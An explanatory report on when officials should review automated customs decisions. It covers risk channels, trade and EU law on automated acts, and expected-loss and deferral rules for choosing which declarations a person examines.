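# Human review of high-value and unusual decisions in automated customs and trade administration

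## How customs decisions are automated and where people step in

Customs administrations collect duties and import taxes on goods that cross a country's border, keep out prohibited or dangerous products, and enforce other ministries' rules, from food hygiene to export controls. Most of this work starts with a declaration, in which a trader or a hired broker describes the goods. In the European Union, electronic data now exist for all imported goods, according to the European Commission's *Guidance and legal text on temporary flat fee on low-value imports* (2026).

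Software has helped to sort those data for decades. The International Monetary Fund technical note *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (Aslett, González and colleagues, 2024) traces the automation of core processes to the 1970s and 1980s. Administrations also began then to choose enforcement targets with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Image recognition for cargo scans came in the late 1990s. Since the 2010s, administrations have invested heavily in machine learning, in which a program learns rules from past cases.

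As these programs do more, an administration must decide more often which outputs can take effect automatically and which must wait for an official. A human review gate is a rule that holds an output until an official has examined it. The review threshold is the value, score or degree of unusualness above which a case goes to a person.

### One consignment, from declaration to audit

In an invented example, a firm that assembles electric scooters buys 1,000 motor controllers for $40 each, or $40,000 in all, from a supplier it has never used before. Its broker files a declaration, and three of the entries determine most of the customs bill.

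The duty on a shipment depends partly on its tariff classification, a code from a standard list of goods that fixes the rate. Suppose a country charges 2% on electrical control equipment and 10% on scooter parts, and a controller made for scooters could plausibly fall under either. Duty also depends on the customs value, the amount to which the rate applies. This is normally the price paid, with adjustments for costs such as freight, which countries treat differently. Origin matters too. It is the country where the goods were legally produced, which may not be the country that shipped them. If that country is a trade-agreement partner, the duty can fall to zero.

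So the duty on the same boxes may be nothing, $800 if they are classified as control equipment, or $4,000 if they are classified as scooter parts. If customs establishes that the true price was $60 and not $40, the duty on scooter parts rises to $6,000, and only this dispute over price suggests that anyone has lied.

The customs system checks the declaration against fixed rules, such as whether a licence is missing. It often also computes a risk score, which estimates how likely the declaration is to be false or unlawful, or how much revenue a check would recover. The system uses the results to assign the goods to a channel. In the yellow channel, an officer examines the declaration and its documents. Timor-Leste Customs tells importers that irregularities may lead to the goods being moved to the red channel. There, an officer physically inspects the consignment, sometimes alongside another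 agency. For live animals, Timor-Leste Customs expects someone from the agriculture ministry to take part.

Customs releases green-channel goods without physical inspection, though an official may still check the documents. Under the Indonesian rules set out in DDTC News' *What Are Red, Yellow, Green and Main Partners of Customs Channels?*, officials examine the documents after ordering the goods' release. Those rules combine the importer's risk rating with that of the goods, so a medium-risk importer gets green for low-risk goods, and a low-risk importer gets it for medium-risk goods as well. Indonesia has a separate priority channel for selected partner firms. Many countries have some form of trusted-trader status, which gives vetted firms fewer checks and faster release.

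Suppose the system puts the scooter firm's declaration into the yellow channel because the supplier is unfamiliar. A flow chart in the Vanuatu Electronic Single Window's *Declaration Process Imports* (2017) shows roughly what happens next. An officer opens the declaration, checks why the system selected it, verifies the documents and starts an inspection record. If the documents leave any doubt, an examiner opens the boxes and adds the findings to the record. The officer then reads the examiner's report and re-routes the declaration to green or to blue, a channel that usually marks goods for a check after they have left customs.

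Customs can release goods, meaning let them go, before anyone has settled the final bill. World Trade Organization rules require members to have procedures for this, according to guidance from the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body of customs administrations. The firm can therefore be fitting controllers to scooters while its broker still argues about whether the duty rate is 2% or 10%. Perhaps two years later, customs carries out a post-clearance audit, a check of the firm's records after release. A program may well have picked the firm for that audit, too. The auditors find a second payment of $10,000 to the supplier that never appeared on the invoice. At the 10% rate, the firm owes another $1,000.

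### Three kinds of output

Software touched this consignment at several points, and the consequences of a mistake differ a good deal between them.

Selection for inspection only directs officers' attention, but if it misses a fraud, the state loses the duty, and if it misses a hazard, a dangerous product reaches the shops. A false alarm wastes officers' time and leaves the trader with a delay, storage charges and possibly an idle assembly line. According to the European Commission, about 95% of EU import declarations clear within an hour, so a wait until the next day is already unusual.

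A yellow or red result automatically brings in an official, while a green result takes effect without human review. Adding a gate to the yellow and red channels can therefore spare honest traders some needless inspections, but it does little about fraud in declarations the system has cleared. The administration also does not find out what it missed, because it learns the truth only about goods that somebody inspected. Models trained on inspection results therefore learn from a biased sample, a problem known as selective labels.

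Advice on a tariff code or a value, by contrast, takes effect only when a trader or an officer adopts it. Aslett and colleagues describe an embellished scenario in which a customs chatbot helps importers classify goods but, despite extensive testing, gives some traders poor information. The scenario isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the cost of an error can be calculated. If the scooter firm wrongly adopts the 2% code and receives one such shipment a month, the state loses $3,200 each time, or $38,400 a year. If auditors reverse the code after three years, the firm owes $115,200, perhaps with penalties, on scooters it has already priced and sold. If the 2% code is correct and the firm adopts the higher-rate code instead, it overpays by the same amount and may never find out.

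In another of the note's scenarios, a system suggests a large adjustment to tax auditors. The auditors, who have had good experiences with the system, propose the figure to the taxpayer, who agrees at once. They then wonder whether they should have looked harder. The scenario shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, from the auditors' point of view.

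The third kind of decision is on requests from firms, such as for an exemption from duty on a part they cannot buy at home, an import licence, or a refund of overpaid duty. If no person intervenes, the system's output is the decision. A refund that goes to a fraudster is hard to get back, and a licence for a dangerous chemical can lead to harm that no later payment repairs. A wrongful refusal harms the trader. Without its exemption, the scooter firm pays 10% more for a part than a rival whose application succeeded, and a firm without a licence may be unable to trade at all.

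Aslett and colleagues give an illustrative table that rates the risk of each customs use of AI and marks those where they suggest human involvement. Cargo targeting, channel selection and the choice of audit cases all get a high rating and the mark. The table omits requests for exemptions and licences, perhaps because few administrations had automated them by 2024. The nearest entry is in the companion table for tax, where risk assessment of refunds gets a medium rating and the mark. The low rating and missing mark for trader risk profiling are more questionable. Where a profile feeds into selection, a mistaken one affects each of a firm's declarations, and an officer who reviews a single yellow-channel case may have no reason to question it.

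### Four places for a person

In the most demanding arrangement, every output of a given kind needs an official's approval before the decision is made. The official can accept the system's recommendation or issue an override, which is a decision to depart from it. Aslett and colleagues use the common term "human in the loop" for processes in which people may take part in all final decisions. How much protection this gives depends on the official's time and information. An official who approves a case every twenty seconds has little chance to use the override power well.

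When officers review only exceptions, routine cases go straight through and the system holds the rest for review. The WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a project report that the organisation has not formally approved, leans towards this approach. It would have AI handle routine tasks while officers take complex cases and anomalies the model has not been trained on. The reasoning is sensible but omits a step, because something has to recognise an anomaly before it can be sent to an officer.

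Officials may instead be able to intervene while the system runs. They watch the results and can pull out a declaration, change a rule or switch the system off, for instance if an update suddenly sends every declaration at a port to the green channel. In the IMF note, "human on the loop" covers both this oversight and intervention in critical decisions. Officials can catch faults that show up as a pattern this way, but they will usually miss a single bad decision.

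Finally, reviewers audit finished decisions, including those that officials made. This differs from a post-clearance audit, which examines the firm's records rather than the administration's. Reviewers rely on a decision log, which records the system's output, what the official saw and did, and why. An audit can recover unpaid duty, but it cannot undo a trader's week-long delay or reliably retrieve a dangerous toy that has already reached a child, so it corrects revenue errors much better than safety errors.

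An administration can combine these arrangements, and channel selection probably needs more than one. Aslett and colleagues single out channel selection as a step that officials may be tempted to "automate and forget".

### Why officials cannot review everything

Customs authorities handle too many goods for officials to approve every decision in advance, though that would be the obvious choice with enough staff. The European Commission's *Goods bought online* puts the number of low-value items that entered the EU in 2025 at close to 5.9 billion, mostly online purchases in consignments worth less than €150. Spending one minute on each item would take 98 million hours, or the work of roughly 61,000 officers at 1,600 hours a year each.

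That flow has since shrunk. The EU began charging a €3 duty on such items in July 2026, and small-parcel imports fell by 60% over three months, according to Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026). Curierul Național's *CESE* (2026), citing the EU's Economic and Social Committee, puts the fall at 70%. Even if a 60% fall lasted all year, checking each item for one minute would occupy nearly 25,000 officers. The European Commission's *EU Customs Union* also counts over 590 million ordinary import items in 2024, besides the online sales. At ten minutes each, a modest allowance for reading an invoice and checking a code, checking them would take the same 98 million hours.

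Few items are actually checked. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* reports that EU customs carried out 387,588 product-compliance checks in 2025, or 65 per million items, down from 203 per million in 2022. Those figures cover checks on safety and standards, not duty, but they give a sense of how thinly officers are spread.

### Which cases deserve the attention

A high-value decision is one with a large sum or serious harm at stake, whatever the type of goods. Price alone is not enough to decide what people should review, because even a €6 toy can choke a child. Low-value items make up about 97% of EU import parcels but only about 2.1% of import value, on the European Commission's figures. Reviewing only expensive items would therefore remove nearly the whole queue at little risk to revenue, but it would also leave many hazardous goods unreviewed. When EU authorities checked 20,000 toys and small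 electronics, more than half broke product standards, and 84% of those sent on to a laboratory proved dangerous (European Commission, 2026). Inspectors had targeted these goods, so the rates do not apply to all parcels.

An anomalous case is one unlike those the model has seen. It may be entirely innocent, but its risk score is unreliable, whether low or high. The scooter firm's $40,000 order from an unknown supplier is anomalous, but a gate based only on value would miss it because the sum is modest. A gate based only on anomalies would miss a refinery's monthly $5 million cargo from the same seller, even in a month when the refinery misstates its price by a plausible 3%.

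Low-value activity is production by a firm that adds little value, such as simple assembly, and is unrelated to either idea. The scooter firm does low-value activity even when it imports a million dollars' worth of parts, while a laboratory doing advanced research may import a single cheap sample.

### Two worries

One worry is that automated tools keep firms in low-value activity. A model trained on past declarations is more reliable on familiar trade. While the scooter firm keeps buying the same kits from the same seller, its goods are likely to go through the green channel. If it starts to design its own controllers, it will need chips, test equipment and small trial batches, under codes it has never used and at prices with no close comparison. Any of these might raise its risk score or exceed a threshold for unusualness, delaying its goods just as it tries to move into higher-value work.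 An exemption system trained mostly on applications from assemblers could make similar errors. This mechanism is plausible, but it may not operate in practice, or its effect may be too small to change what firms do.

The other worry is that human review entrenches official discretion, the freedom of an official to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Review is meant to allow some discretion, but an officer who can hold a container can also take a bribe to release it, or let a friend's container through. The WCO's declaration on integrity in customs therefore asks administrations to set up automated systems, where possible, to "minimize the opportunity for the inappropriate exercise of official discretion". The 2025 project report recommends that officers validate AI outputs, and acknowledges that this validation needs a robust integrity policy to guard against bias and corruption.

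The remedies conflict with each other. Sending unusual declarations to an experienced officer could protect the growing scooter firm from the effects of a bad score, but it would also give that officer power over a firm that delays would hurt.

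## What the law requires of human decisions in customs

Few rules of customs law require a person to look at a case before a decision takes effect. Most name the authority that decides and give the trader a way to contest the decision, usually through written reasons and an appeal, and sometimes a hearing beforehand. An administration can therefore lawfully automate many decisions, provided it can explain each adverse one to the trader. Explaining a decision is fairly easy when the system applies a list of fixed rules and much harder with many machine-learning models.

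### World trade rules

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty in force since 2017, encourages risk scoring. Under Article 7.4, members must, as far as possible, concentrate customs checks on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. They may select consignments for checks at random or by criteria such as tariff code, origin, value and the trader's record. The main limit is that selection must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. A model that flags one country's goods mainly because inspectors used to open that country's boxes might break this rule, but an exporter would struggle to prove it without the selection data, which customs administrations guard closely.

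Article 4 of the same agreement entitles anyone who receives an administrative decision from customs to the reasons for it and to an appeal, either to a higher or independent authority or to a court. A footnote limits this to decisions that affect the legal rights and obligations of a specific person in an individual case. A decision to move the scooter firm's controllers from the 2% code to the 10% code clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether a decision to send the boxes to the red channel does, since it delays the goods but leaves the firm's legal position unchanged.

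Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires members to administer their customs rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable manner. Software helps with uniformity because two ports that run the same model on the same declaration get the same score. Human review can reduce this uniformity if officers at one port override the model far more often than officers at another.

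The Customs Valuation Agreement affects the use of models most directly. Suppose a scooter firm declares imported controllers at $40 each, and a model trained on other importers' declarations estimates $60. Customs cannot simply charge duty on $60, because the agreement starts from the price actually paid. Under a 1995 WTO decision on doubtful values, customs may ask the importer for further evidence. If it still has reasonable doubts after the reply, or gets no reply, it may reject the declared price, but first it must give the importer its grounds, in writing if asked, and a fair chance to respond.

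Even then, customs cannot simply adopt the model's figure. It has to work through a fixed order of alternatives: the price of identical goods, then of similar goods, then a value worked back from the resale price, then one built up from production costs. It may use a more flexible method only if all of these fail, and Article 7 bans arbitrary or fictitious values and official minimum prices under that method. A well-tested estimate may not be arbitrary, but it describes what such goods usually cost, while the agreement requires a value for particular goods in a particular sale. The model should be used to raise doubts about the declared value and to help an officer find a comparable shipment. If the officer finds one, the new value is based on that shipment.

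Article 16 also entitles an importer who asks in writing to a written explanation of how customs determined the value. An officer who can say only that the system predicted $60 has not explained how the value was determined.

### From risk signal to inspection in the new EU code

The EU's new customs code, adopted in 2026, names each step between an automated flag and an official act. The full text is in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026). All the national delegations voted for it in a procedure that ended on 3 September, according to the Council's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3931/26* (2026). EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026) dates the resulting law, Regulation 2026/2108, to 16 September and its publication to 19 September. The law entered into force the next day, but most of it applies only from 20 September 2027, and the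 2013 code governs until then.

Article 5 of the Council's text defines the steps.

| Step | Meaning | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk signal | An indication of a possible risk | No. Automated processing produces it |
| Risk analysis result | A finding that the risk is or is not present | No. An automatic process may make the finding, or a person may assess the signal |
| Control recommendation | A conclusion on whether to act on the risk and, where relevant, when and where | Not stated. It comes from a customs authority or the new EU Customs Authority |
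| Control decision | The act that settles whether a check takes place | Not stated. National customs authorities take it |
| Control result | The outcome of the check | Not stated |

If the scooter firm imported into the EU, the unfamiliar supplier might trigger a risk signal. The system could conclude by itself that there was a risk of undervaluation, or pass the signal to an analyst. The national administration would then receive a recommendation to check the invoice and decide whether to follow it.

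The code expressly allows full automation up to the second step. Article 55 goes a little further and has authorities base their choice of whom and what to check "primarily on automated risk analysis". For the last steps, the code names the institution responsible but leaves open whether a person there has to act. The EU Customs Authority, a new central body, issues recommendations, and only national authorities take control decisions. That division protects the member states' control over their own officers and ports, but it doesn't require any officer to look at the file.

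Under Article 38(4), acts that authorities perform through the EU Customs Data Hub, the shared platform that will replace national systems, remain their acts "even if they have been automated". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, applies this even where the authority's only involvement was an electronic message through the hub. An administration that wrongly refuses to release goods therefore cannot blame the software or the central platform, and a trader knows whom to challenge. But the rule also implies that automated acts are valid. Any requirement for human review at the control decision will have to come from national law or the administration's own instructions.

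### "Comply or explain"

Under Article 58, a national authority that does not follow a control recommendation must explain this to the EU Customs Authority. Under the accompanying recital, the national authority should have "compelling reasons". This is stricter than the article, but recitals guide interpretation without creating duties of their own. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed framework.

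There is a good case for the rule because customs controls differ between member states, and a fraudster can bring goods in wherever checks are lightest. The common risk analysis would be of little use if one port could quietly ignore warnings that all the others acted on. The Council of the European Union also required the EU Customs Authority to manage the number of recommendations where customs offices lack the resources to follow them.

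Officers must justify their decision only if they disagree with a recommendation to open a container, and they must write that justification for a body in another country. An officer with a long queue will be tempted to order the inspection anyway, leaving honest traders with storage charges and delays. The procedure therefore encourages automation bias, whatever the officer's own habits. The Commission could reduce this incentive by asking for brief reasons in a random sample of the cases where officers agreed.

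The duty also does nothing about frauds that the common analysis misses, because when the analysis wrongly passes a consignment, it makes no recommendation and there is nothing to explain.

### What happens when nobody decides

Under Article 77, if customs does not select goods for any control within a reasonable period, the law treats them as released. For most imports, the period starts when the goods reach their final destination, and for online sales to consumers, when they arrive in the EU. The Commission will set its length, which may vary with the type of traffic. According to the Council of the European Union's text, the rule is meant to give traders legal certainty without obliging customs to react to every consignment. Given the billions of small items that reach the EU each year, it is hard to see how else the system could work.

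Fraud can go undetected without a person or machine making any decision. Release does not prove that the goods comply, and customs may still examine the accounts afterwards, as well as the goods if it can find them.

Silence has other effects elsewhere in the code. When a firm applies for a decision, such as an authorisation to import parts duty-free for processing and re-export, customs normally has 120 days from accepting the application, and can usually extend this by up to 30. If it misses the deadline, the firm may treat the silence as a refusal and appeal. If customs has suspended the release of goods to consult another authority, such as a product-safety regulator, and gets no reply by the legal deadline (five days if no other law sets one), it must release them. An overloaded office that misses these deadlines therefore lets goods through without its response and leaves applicants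 without the decisions they need. Faster green channels don't help a firm that is still waiting for human review of an authorisation it depends on.

### How much proof a hold requires

Under the code, customs needs stronger grounds for decisions that have greater consequences for the trader. It may carry out any control it considers necessary, so a risk score is enough to justify an inspection. To suspend release on its own initiative, it needs reason to believe that the goods do not comply with the rules or present a serious risk. To refuse release, it needs evidence that the goods do not comply or that the data are inaccurate, unless a formal condition, such as providing a required certificate, has not been met.

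A high score from a model with a good record might amount to a "reason to believe", but it is hard to see it as "evidence" about the particular boxes, because it shows only that similar declarations have often been false. If courts read the words this way, moving from suspension to refusal will in practice require an officer, a laboratory or at least a document, even though no article requires human involvement.

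Article 66(4) runs counter to this. Once customs has found non-compliant goods, it must assess whether goods in other consignments present a similar risk, using criteria that the Commission has yet to write. If they do, customs may deem those goods non-compliant too and refuse to release them without anyone inspecting them, unless the importer proves that they comply. This is sensible for a thousand identical chargers from one factory. It becomes dangerous if "similar" comes to mean whatever a model groups together, because the importer would then have to rebut a resemblance that it cannot see. The case for requiring human review before such a decision seems stronger here than anywhere else in the code, and the Commission could write that requirement into the criteria.

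### Reasons, hearings and appeals

The code defines a customs decision as an act that rules on a particular case and has legal effects for the person concerned. Before customs takes a decision that would harm an applicant, it must tell the applicant its grounds and allow time for a reply. The decision must then set out the grounds and mention the right of appeal. Article 13 extends these requirements to decisions that nobody applied for, such as a demand for unpaid duty. The 2013 code already contains all of these requirements.

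The exceptions to the hearing are broad. Customs may decide without one when a threat to safety, health or the environment requires it, when a hearing would prejudice a fraud investigation, or when a threat to public finances is serious enough to require it. Risk models are used most in these cases. Customs must still give reasons in its final decision, so a trader who learns of a refusal only afterwards is entitled to know why it was made.

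The requirement to give reasons puts a practical limit on automated refusals. If a program rejects a scooter firm's application for duty-free processing because it resembles past applications that failed, customs still has to state which legal condition the firm does not meet. For instance, the firm's stock records may not be able to show where imported parts went. An official, or conceivably another program, must connect the first program's output to a condition in the law and to facts about this firm. If neither can, customs has no lawful ground to refuse, however accurate the first program is on average.

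Appeals run in at least two stages, the first before customs or another designated body and the second before a higher independent one. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision, but customs must suspend it if there is good reason to think it unlawful or if the trader might suffer irreparable damage. Customs usually asks for a guarantee where duty is at stake. For a small importer, suspension matters as much as the right to appeal, because a firm that wins after eighteen months may already have lost its customers.

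It is uncertain whether a control decision is a customs decision in this sense. The code's term for it is "individual act", and it affects the importer, which pays to transport the goods to the place of examination and can no longer correct its data once customs has announced an examination. But it rules only on whether to inspect, and if customs gave reasons for every selection, smugglers would soon learn the criteria. As a likely result, traders can contest an inspection's findings but have little recourse against being selected repeatedly.

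Firms can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking customs in advance for a decision on binding information. The decision fixes the tariff code, origin or valuation treatment of specified goods for three years and binds both customs and the firm. The scooter firm could use one to settle whether the 2% or 10% rate applies before its first shipment, and customs could not then reopen the question for those goods because of a classification model's output.

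### Traders who release their own goods

The code's most far-reaching delegation is to companies. The Council of the European Union's text keeps authorised economic operators, the EU's existing trusted traders, and adds a higher tier called Trust and Check traders. From 1 July 2028, customs may authorise these traders to release goods on its behalf when the goods reach their premises, without waiting for an official.

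To qualify as a Trust and Check trader, a firm needs at least two years of regular customs operations, a record free of serious or repeated infringements, sound finances and adequate safety procedures. It must also give customs authorities access to relevant commercial and customs records, and data on its goods as close to real time as technology allows. The authorities must consider the characteristics of small firms when applying these criteria. They visit each Trust and Check trader at least every two years, compared with every three years for an ordinary authorised operator.

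The safeguard here applies to the firm rather than to each consignment. A trader that releases ten consignments every working day makes about 5,000 releases between two visits, and Article 78 does not itself require anyone at the firm to approve them one by one, so warehouse software might do it. Customs can still order a check at any time, suspend the arrangement if it identifies a new serious financial risk, and take the decision back when a trader authorised to run its own checks reports a suspect product. If the trader is involved in fraud, customs must suspend its status. If there are lesser signs of non-compliance, the EU Customs Authority may check the trader together with the national administrations concerned and recommend suspension or revocation. If the national response is insufficient, the Commission can call on the member state to suspend or revoke the status by a set deadline.

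How well this works depends on whether anyone examines the data stream. A firm with excellent records can still undervalue every shipment by 5%, and a site visit that tests procedures may not reveal it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes these as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, has entries for border control and law enforcement, so one might expect it to cover customs targeting.

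Software for ordinary customs work is nevertheless not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's border entry concerns travellers, migrants and asylum seekers, so it covers software that assesses the risk posed by a person who wants to enter the EU, but not software that assesses goods. The law-enforcement entry is closer, because customs officers also investigate smuggling. But recital 59 states that systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. Such proceedings include risk scoring of declarations, valuation checks and tariff-code suggestions.

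Under the EU AI Act, whether a tool is high-risk depends on its purpose, so some tools used by a customs administration can qualify. A tool that evaluates the reliability of evidence in a criminal smuggling case, or one that identifies passengers by their faces, may well be high-risk. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that an individual will commit a crime. Under Recital 42, the ban does not cover customs tools that predict where drugs or illicit goods are likely to be, for example from known trafficking routes.

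Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

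The EU AI Act currently leaves the most common customs uses of AI to customs law. An administration could still apply Article 14 of the Act voluntarily to its declaration scoring, and would lose little by doing so.

### Why data protection law rarely helps a company

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general right to a human decision. It protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its exceptions include processing that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

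The right belongs to a "data subject", who must be a living person. A self-employed importer trading under her own name therefore has the right, but a limited company with identical goods and scores does not, however badly an automated refusal harms the company. The Council of the European Union expects most customs data to be non-personal, with exceptions such as the names of people who act for a firm.

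Where Article 22 does protect a trader, adding a token reviewer may not be enough to avoid it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the body that receives it draws strongly on it. A customs administration might likewise be making automated decisions if its officer approves every high score. Even a protected trader may not learn much, because the new code allows customs to restrict access to personal data where disclosure would jeopardise controls or an investigation.

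### The United States

American rules govern how agencies use AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The office asked agencies to test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to seek review.

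Some customs uses meet that definition and others do not. A model that largely determines which shipments officers search for fentanyl affects safety and plausibly qualifies. A program that suggests a tariff code to a specialist, who then classifies the goods independently, probably does not, because its output is not the principal basis of the decision. A system whose suggestions specialists nearly always accept is harder to place. The specialists formally make the decisions, but the agency would have to examine how often they override the system to know whether they do so in practice.

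Importers have an older and firmer protection, the right to protest. Once customs has liquidated an entry, or made its final calculation of the duty, the importer generally has 180 days to contest the value, classification or rate. If customs denies the protest, the importer can pay the duty and sue in the Court of International Trade, which decides the matter afresh on the evidence presented to it. An importer who thinks a program chose the wrong classification code therefore only has to prove that the code is wrong, without showing how the program made the error.

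A decision to inspect goods is not on the list of decisions an importer can protest. But if customs detains goods and has not decided whether to admit them within 30 days of their presentation for examination, the law generally treats the delay as a decision to exclude them, which the importer can protest.

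## How to decide which cases a person should review

Customs law mostly lets administrations choose which automated outputs an official examines before they take effect. They can select the cases where review would, on average, prevent a loss greater than the cost of the officer's time plus the cost of delay to traders who have done nothing wrong.

### The expected-loss rule

Let *p* be the probability that a declaration is false, *L* the duty the state would lose, and *d* the share of frauds that officers catch when they look. A review then saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. It costs an amount *c* in officers' time. With probability 1 − *p* the trader is honest, and the delay costs that trader an amount *h*. So:

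net gain = (*p* × *d* × *L*) − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

Suppose officers catch 80% of frauds, a review costs $100 and a delay costs an honest trader $300. Three invented declarations are waiting.

| Declaration | Duty at risk | Chance of fraud | Average loss prevented | Officer's time | Average cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 2% | $640 | $100 | $294 | $246 |
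| B | $3,000 | 40% | $960 | $100 | $180 | $680 |
| C | $500 | 90% | $360 | $100 | $30 | $230 |

All three reviews are worth doing if officers have time. If they have time for only one, B is the best choice, because reviewing it gains $680, more than reviewing A and C together. A value threshold would instead select A, which has the most duty at stake, and a risk-score threshold would select C, which is almost certainly false.

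By the same formula, a review breaks even when the probability of fraud is (*c* + *h*) ÷ (*d* × *L* + *h*). This is about 1.2% for a declaration with A's duty at stake, 15% for B's and 57% for C's, so a single cut-off for the risk score can't suit all declarations. With a cut-off of 50%, officers would lose money reviewing declarations like C with a fraud probability between 50% and 57%. They would also miss a declaration like A with a 10% chance of fraud, where a review gains $2,830 on average.

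The rule treats a dollar of recovered duty as equal to a dollar of delay, which is debatable. Recovered duty moves money from a trader to the treasury, while a delay that idles an assembly line causes a permanent loss of production. If an administration counts recovered duty at half its face value, A's net gain becomes a loss of $74 and B's falls to $200. On the other hand, the formula leaves out deterrence, which may be the main benefit of checks.

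For dangerous goods, *L* has to include the harm they could cause. A consignment of toys may be duty-free, but if it has a 5% chance of containing a choking hazard, and the administration puts the likely harm at $50,000, a review prevents $2,000 of loss on average. Any threshold officials choose implies a price on injuries, even if they dislike setting one.

### Fewer officers than cases

A positive net gain is not enough to justify a review when officers lack time for every such case. Reviewing A costs $100 and some delay, but if that leaves B unreviewed, it also costs the $680 that reviewing B would have gained. On a busy day, the minimum gain required for review should therefore rise to the gain from the last case that officers have time to review.

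Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, proved that taking cases in order of expected payoff is optimal, even if nobody knows in advance how many investigators will be available. Their proof assumes that every review takes one slot of equal length. If reviews differ in length, officers should rank them by gain per unit of time. If B took three times as long as the others, its net gain would fall to $480, or $160 per slot, and it would rank below both A and C.

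In the same paper, Vanderschueren and colleagues criticise how institutions usually build risk models. Standard models are trained to be equally accurate on all cases, including the great majority that no investigator will reach. The researchers instead trained models to get the top of the ranking right, and these earned a higher expected profit than the standard approach on data from a wide range of business applications. This problem is severe in customs because officers can check so few declarations.

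Declarations also arrive throughout the day, and customs can't hold the morning's goods until evening to rank them against the afternoon's. It has to set a cut-off based on past traffic and accept that the cut-off will sometimes be wrong. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) judges selection methods in this setting by the share of all frauds they select with a given inspection capacity. This is more useful to a customs manager than a model's overall accuracy, which can be high simply because nearly all declarations are honest.

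### Chow's rule and the reviewer's own mistakes

A suggested tariff code may be wrong even when there is no fraud. Chow's rule (1970) sets out when a program should answer and when it should pass the case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and passing the case on counts as a fixed loss *c*, below one half. The program should answer only if its best answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), *c* varies from case to case, which suits customs better.

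For the scooter firm's shipment of controllers, a wrong code costs either the state or the firm $3,200. A review costs $400 including the delay, or one-eighth as much. The suggested code should therefore stand without review only if the program gives it more than an 87.5% chance of being right. For a shipment ten times as large, that threshold is 98.75%.

This works only if the program is right seven times in eight when it is "87.5% sure". *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. If a customs office's program is overconfident about chemicals but reliable about footwear, the office could require a higher confidence for chemicals before a case skips human review.

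Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every referral, whether or not the reviewer gets the answer right. Learning to defer, a more recent approach, takes the reviewer's errors into account. The formula in *AI, Meet Human* (2024) adds the machine's losses on the cases it keeps to the human's losses on the cases it hands over, and the system is trained to minimize that total. If a program is 70% sure of the code for an industrial solvent, Chow's rule would normally send the case to an officer. But if general officers get such codes right only 60% of the time, learning to defer would leave the case with the program or send it to a chemist.

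Reviewing A is no longer worth its cost if officers catch fewer than about half of such frauds. False accusations matter even more, because wrongly charging an honest trader the full $40,000 does as much damage as missing a fraud, and honest traders in A's position outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1. If officers wrongly charged just 0.6% of the honest traders, the $246 gain would disappear unless appeals corrected the mistakes. A later section covers experiments that give some idea of reviewers' real error rates.

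*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a team. Its system estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, which is roughly what a customs archive holds. In tests on financial fraud alerts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts were simulated, so the gain with real officers could be larger or smaller.

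Alves and colleagues also warn against training a model only for the cases it will decide itself. Such a model does worst on the cases meant for people, which it would also have to decide during a strike.

Handing over a case completely can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes cases where the model and the expert each have information the other lacks. Even the best possible handover policy then does worse than a model that uses the expert's information. For instance, a program may have data on the usual price of motor controllers, while an officer learns from the contract that this batch comes without software. The officer could enter that fact and let the program recalculate instead of starting over.

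### Why high-value cases need their own gate

In the example, B is a better choice for review than A only because A's estimated fraud probability is 2%. Above about 3.3%, A would be the better choice. Each percentage point of error in the estimated probability changes A's net gain by $323, compared with $27 for B and $7 for C.

Risk models are unlikely to be precise about expensive consignments. An administration would need the results of about 450 comparable inspections to estimate a 2% fraud rate to within 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is the best argument for a separate value threshold, above which a person reviews every case whatever its score. Ranking by expected gain relies most on the score in these high-value cases, where a small error costs the most.

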